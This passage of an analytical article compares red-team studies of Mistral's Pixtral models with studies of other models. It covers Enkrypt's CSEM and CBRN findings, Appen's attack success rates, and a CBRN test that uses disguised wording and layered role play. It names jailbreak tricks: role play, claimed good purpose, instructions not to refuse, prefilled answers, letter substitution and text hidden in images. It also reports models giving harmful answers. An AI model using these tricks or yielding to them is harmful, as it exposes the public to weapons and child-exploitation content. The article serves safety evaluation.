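Enkrypt AI concluded that Pixtral might suit narrowly defined applications, but strongly advised anyone using it to add protections. Its first proposal was to train the model further on the red-team data with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to give the better one. Developers who did this would need to test the result with new prompts, because a model may learn to refuse the prompts it was trained on without becoming safer in general.

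The company also recommended continuous automated testing, guardrails that adjust to the context of a conversation, and logging inputs and answers so that staff can respond to problems. Finally, it wanted developers to publish a "risk card" that tells customers about a model's weaknesses. These measures are sensible, and Enkrypt sells several as services.

They would mostly help organisations that want to keep their own staff or customers from getting harmful answers, and would do little to stop someone who has downloaded Pixtral 12B to get such answers.

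## What did Mistral reply, and do other tests agree?

Mistral responded to Enkrypt in a short statement to the broadcaster Euronews. Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, quoted a spokesperson who said that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety". The spokesperson called red teaming for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "an essential work" and said "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. The spokesperson also promised that Mistral would examine the report in detail.

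Thorn's spokesperson gave Davies a different account, saying that Thorn was not then working with Mistral specifically on red teaming, though the two were in discussions. Mistral may have been thinking of a broader child-safety initiative that it had joined with Thorn the year before. But most readers of Mistral's statement would have assumed that Thorn was already helping to test its models.

Mistral's quoted reply is only about child safety. The article also covers Enkrypt's findings on chemical and other weapons, but includes no reply from Mistral about them.

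Amazon hosted the version of Pixtral Large that Enkrypt tested, but it's unclear what, if anything, Amazon said about the findings. IT Edge News' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack* has one line about Amazon emphasising collaboration on safety measures, with no quotation. The article contains the phrase "we think your readers will want to know", so it looks like a reprinted publicity email, and the line may not come from Amazon.

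### Mistral's child-safety commitments

Mistral lists the promises it made alongside Thorn and other companies in Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, a page on its website. Several of them apply directly to Pixtral. Mistral undertook to:

- red-team its models for CSEM and use the results in training;
- assess each model for this risk before hosting it, and deal with any problems it finds;
- detect abusive content in what users submit and in what the models answer;
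- put a child-safety section in its model cards, the pages that describe a model to its users;
- go back and assess the models it already hosts, and update them where necessary.

The page's definition of CSEM includes grooming text and sexual extortion text, so the promises cover the kind of answers Enkrypt was looking for. On the same page, CSAM, the term in Mistral's statement to Euronews, means only images and video, and Pixtral can't produce either. The spokesperson was probably using the term loosely.

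A model that gives unsafe answers to about half of such requests would fail even a small test. Either Mistral didn't run one on Pixtral, or its tests missed the kind of prompt Enkrypt used, or it offered the models despite the results. Its publications don't show which. The technical report on Pixtral 12B contains no safety evaluation. On the model card, Mistral warns that Pixtral 12B has no moderation and tells developers to add their own, but this warning isn't the child-safety section the company had promised. The page of commitments also looks unfinished, with a placeholder where a reference to one of Thorn's documents should be.

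Mistral does not appear to have published a technical response, a retest or a fix after Enkrypt's report, although it could have changed its hosted models without announcing it. It later deprecated both Pixtral models in favour of newer ones, but nothing connects that decision to Enkrypt's findings.

### Two studies from Appen

The most useful check on Enkrypt's results comes from two studies by Appen, which sells training data and human evaluation to AI developers. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested Pixtral 12B, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) then used the same prompts to test Pixtral Large, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen Omni.

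Appen had 26 red teamers write 726 prompts. Half combined text with an image, and the other half were text-only equivalents. The prompts covered illegal activity (334), unethical behaviour (256) and disinformation (136). The red teamers used familiar tricks to get past a model's defences. The most common, used in 254 prompts, was asking the model to play a role. In others, they claimed a good purpose, told the model not to refuse or supplied the opening words of the answer.

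Each model answered each prompt once, in a fresh conversation. People then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included an image. Nobody rated answers to their own prompts. Seventeen people took part in the first round and 12 in the second, and they produced 82,256 ratings, or about 14 per answer.

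The table gives the attack success rates from the appendix of Ford and colleagues, as percentages.

| | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | | | |
| Pixtral 12B | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 9 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| **Second round** | | | |
| Pixtral Large | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen Omni | 34 | 35 | 33 |
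| GPT-5 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

Each Pixtral model did worst in its round. Pixtral 12B failed about three times as often as GPT-4o and seven times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Pixtral Large failed twice as often as GPT-5 and about three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both rounds, Pixtral failed about 1.6 times as often as the Qwen models.

The second round was a harder comparison for Pixtral Large than it appears, because the other models were newer. Ford and colleagues treat Pixtral Large as Pixtral 12B's successor, but Mistral released it only two months after Pixtral 12B, in November 2024. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025.

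Those dates also help show whether Mistral fixed the problem. Appen sent each prompt to all the models at the same time, so the second round can't have started before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, more than four months after Enkrypt's report. The researchers reached every model through its official interface, and Pixtral Large still gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts. If Mistral had added a general safety filter by then, it wasn't working well. A filter aimed only at child exploitation might not have shown up in this test.

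### Why Appen's ratios are so much smaller than 60

Enkrypt and Appen found roughly similar failure rates for Pixtral itself. Enkrypt measured an average of 68% for the two models, and Appen measured rates of 62% and 55%. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the prompts were so different, but Pixtral's rate clearly doesn't explain why one ratio is 60 and the other is 3.

The difference comes from the other models. The 60-fold gap that Enkrypt AI (2025) reported on CSEM means that GPT-4o failed on fewer than 2% of those prompts, but it failed on 19% of Appen's. Even a model that answered every harmful request in Appen's test would fail only about five times as often as GPT-4o.

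The subject matter is probably the main reason. The safety training of GPT-4o and Claude has probably given few subjects more attention than the sexual exploitation of children. Appen's prompts also included much milder requests. One asked for a K-pop singer's home address, and another asked the model to expand a meme into an argument for voting for Donald Trump. Many people would see little wrong with helping with the second, and doing so is not a failure comparable to writing a grooming script. Van Doren and Ford found that disinformation prompts, the category that included the meme, succeeded more often than the others.

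Appen also seems to have set a low threshold for harm. Ford and colleagues say the success rate reflects whether a model produced "any harmful content", and level 2 on their scale means a "minor, negligible impact". They don't explain how they combined a dozen or more ratings of one answer into a single verdict. If they counted everything above level 1, borderline answers raised the careful models' rates a good deal. That would have shrunk the ratios between Pixtral's rate and theirs, because Pixtral's was already high and had less room to rise.

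Enkrypt used only prompts with images, and the gap widens on Appen's image prompts. Pixtral 12B failed on 61% of these, about seven times GPT-4o's rate and twelve times Claude Sonnet 3.5's. These multiples are closer to Enkrypt's result but still far below 60 times.

### Were images to blame?

In *Multimodal AI at Risk*, Enkrypt's chief technology officer, Harshangi (2025), repeated the company's claim that instructions hidden in image files had caused the failures. Enkrypt reported no text-only test, but Appen tested each of its image prompts against a text-only version that used the same trick.

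Text-only prompts succeeded at least as often as prompts with an image on both Pixtral models. For Pixtral 12B the difference was two percentage points, which could be chance. For Pixtral Large it was ten points, or about 36 more successes in 363 prompts, which is less likely to be chance. The success rate on GPT-4o was more than three times as high without an image as with one. Of the eight models, only Qwen VL Plus was much more vulnerable when the prompt included an image.

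Only 89 of Appen's 363 image prompts, though, put the harmful words inside the image, as Enkrypt's did. Another 211 put the harmful request in ordinary text beside a harmless picture, and 63 paired a harmful image with innocent text. If words inside images were especially dangerous, the other prompts could have masked the effect, but Van Doren and Ford found no significant difference between the three methods across their four models. Prompts with the words inside the image had the lowest estimated success rate, 16%, compared with 22% for harmful text beside a harmless picture.

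So Pixtral's main weakness was probably that it rarely refused requests in any form. If so, an image filter alone would help little. Enkrypt could still be right about its own prompts, since Appen didn't test those, and an instruction hidden in an image may well get past a filter that checks only text. But that would be a weakness in the filter, and Pixtral 12B came without one.

### How far to trust Appen's figures

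Neither study had a separate category for CSEM or CBRN weapons, so Appen's results can't confirm or refute Enkrypt's ratios on those subjects. They support the more general finding that Pixtral was much easier to misuse than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All the prompts were in American English, and each conversation was a single exchange.

Appen also has a commercial interest, because it sells the kind of human evaluation the studies rely on, and alarming results are good for that business. But it has less of an obvious reason to single out Mistral.

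The raters mostly agreed with each other. Van Doren and Ford report agreement scores of 0.80 overall and 0.69 for Pixtral 12B, where 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement about Pixtral was over how severe the harm was at the top of the scale. The two rounds used different groups of raters, so a change of a few points between them means little. Pixtral Large may be no safer than Pixtral 12B.

In the main text of the 2026 paper, Ford and colleagues give success rates on image prompts of 72% for Pixtral 12B, 6.7% for GPT-4o and less than 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. None of these figures matches the paper's own table. They do match estimates in Van Doren and Ford, so someone probably copied the wrong figures. Those estimates came from a statistical model and predict the result for a typical prompt and a typical rater. The table counts what happened over all the prompts, so it is the better guide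 to how often each model failed.

On a typical prompt, Pixtral 12B is estimated to fail about 11 times as often as GPT-4o and 25 times as often as Claude. The ratios in the table are smaller because they compare averages, and some prompts worked against almost any model, which raises a safer model's average failure rate far above its rate on a typical prompt. The same answers can therefore give ratios that differ several-fold, depending on whether the comparison uses averages or a typical prompt.

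Other problems are harder to explain:

- Van Doren and Ford give Claude Sonnet 3.5 a rate of 11%, while the later paper gives 9% for the same test.
- Ford and colleagues put Claude's low rates down to frequent refusals. Yet a table in their appendix estimates that Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused outright about 3% of the time or less, and that GPT-4o refused 83% of the image prompts.
- One of their statistical models did not fully converge, which means that the software stopped before it had settled on the best estimates. This weakens the significance tests but doesn't affect the percentages in the table.

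None of this comes near to eliminating the gap between Pixtral and the American models. A two-point error for Claude only changes the ratio from seven to six.

### Enkrypt's later test of other companies' models

Harshangi also wrote that the risks "aren't unique to Mistral", although Enkrypt had offered evidence only about Mistral. Better evidence came from the text-only CBRN test of ten models that Kumar and colleagues published in October 2025. The results date from the second quarter of 2025, about the time of the Pixtral report. The ten models included GPT-4o but not Pixtral.

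The researchers sent each of 200 prompts in three forms: a direct request, a version with disguised wording (for example, with letters replaced by numbers), and a version wrapped in several layers of role play, a technique known as Deep Inception. The median success rate across the ten models was 34% for direct requests, 52% for disguised ones and 86% for role play. Over all three forms, 57% of the attacks succeeded.

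The type of attack made a large difference to some models. Role play raised GPT-4.1's failure rate from 27% to 84% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 17% to 86%. Mistral Small's rate was high for all three types, ranging from 89% to 96%. The wide gap between it and GPT-4.1 on direct requests therefore almost disappeared with role play.

This weakens the claim that Pixtral stood out on CBRN. Its 90% failure rate in May was far above those of the two comparison models, but a user who knows one published trick could get nearly the same rate from GPT-4.1. The ratios of 18 and 40 imply that GPT-4o and Claude refused almost all of the May prompts, so those prompts can't have been a strong test of either model.

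Some models were much safer than others. Claude Opus 4's failure rate never exceeded 28% with any of the three forms. Over the whole test, Mistral Small failed 94% of the time, about seven times as often as Claude, which failed 13% of the time. A model that answers a direct question is also more dangerous than one that has to be tricked, because more people can misuse it. Mistral Small's poor result also suggests that the problem came from how Mistral trained its models in general, not from anything specific to Pixtral.

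### What a fix can reach

Kumar and colleagues shared their findings with the developers before publishing them, which is normal practice in computer security. Just as a software company can respond to such a warning with a patch, Mistral can act on the models it runs on its own servers. It can filter requests and answers, retrain and replace a model, or close the account of someone who abuses it. Amazon's customers can also use Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service that, according to AWS, includes "multimodal toxicity detection". A toxicity filter may not be enough for CBRN, since instructions for making a weapon can be written without abusive language.

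None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral's commitment to reassess old models explicitly covers "currently hosted models", and the company could hardly promise more. Mistral could publish a safer Pixtral 12B for developers who want one, but the people most likely to misuse the old version would have no reason to switch. Those people could also retrain the safer version to stop refusing harmful requests.

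This independence from the developer is also why many companies want open weights. The headline of Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) described the release of Mistral Large 4 as giving companies "more control over their cybersecurity". A hospital, for example, doesn't want its software to change or disappear because a supplier updates it.

Safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to be done before the weights are released if it is to reach every copy. Offering hosted access first can help, because outsiders can report dangerous behaviour while the developer can still correct the weights. For Mistral Large 4, this period lasted 23 days, in line with the schedule in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. That is little time for a study as large as Appen's, but enough to run a few hundred prompts like Enkrypt's. Pixtral 12B had no such period, because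 Mistral shared the torrent before the hosted version was available.
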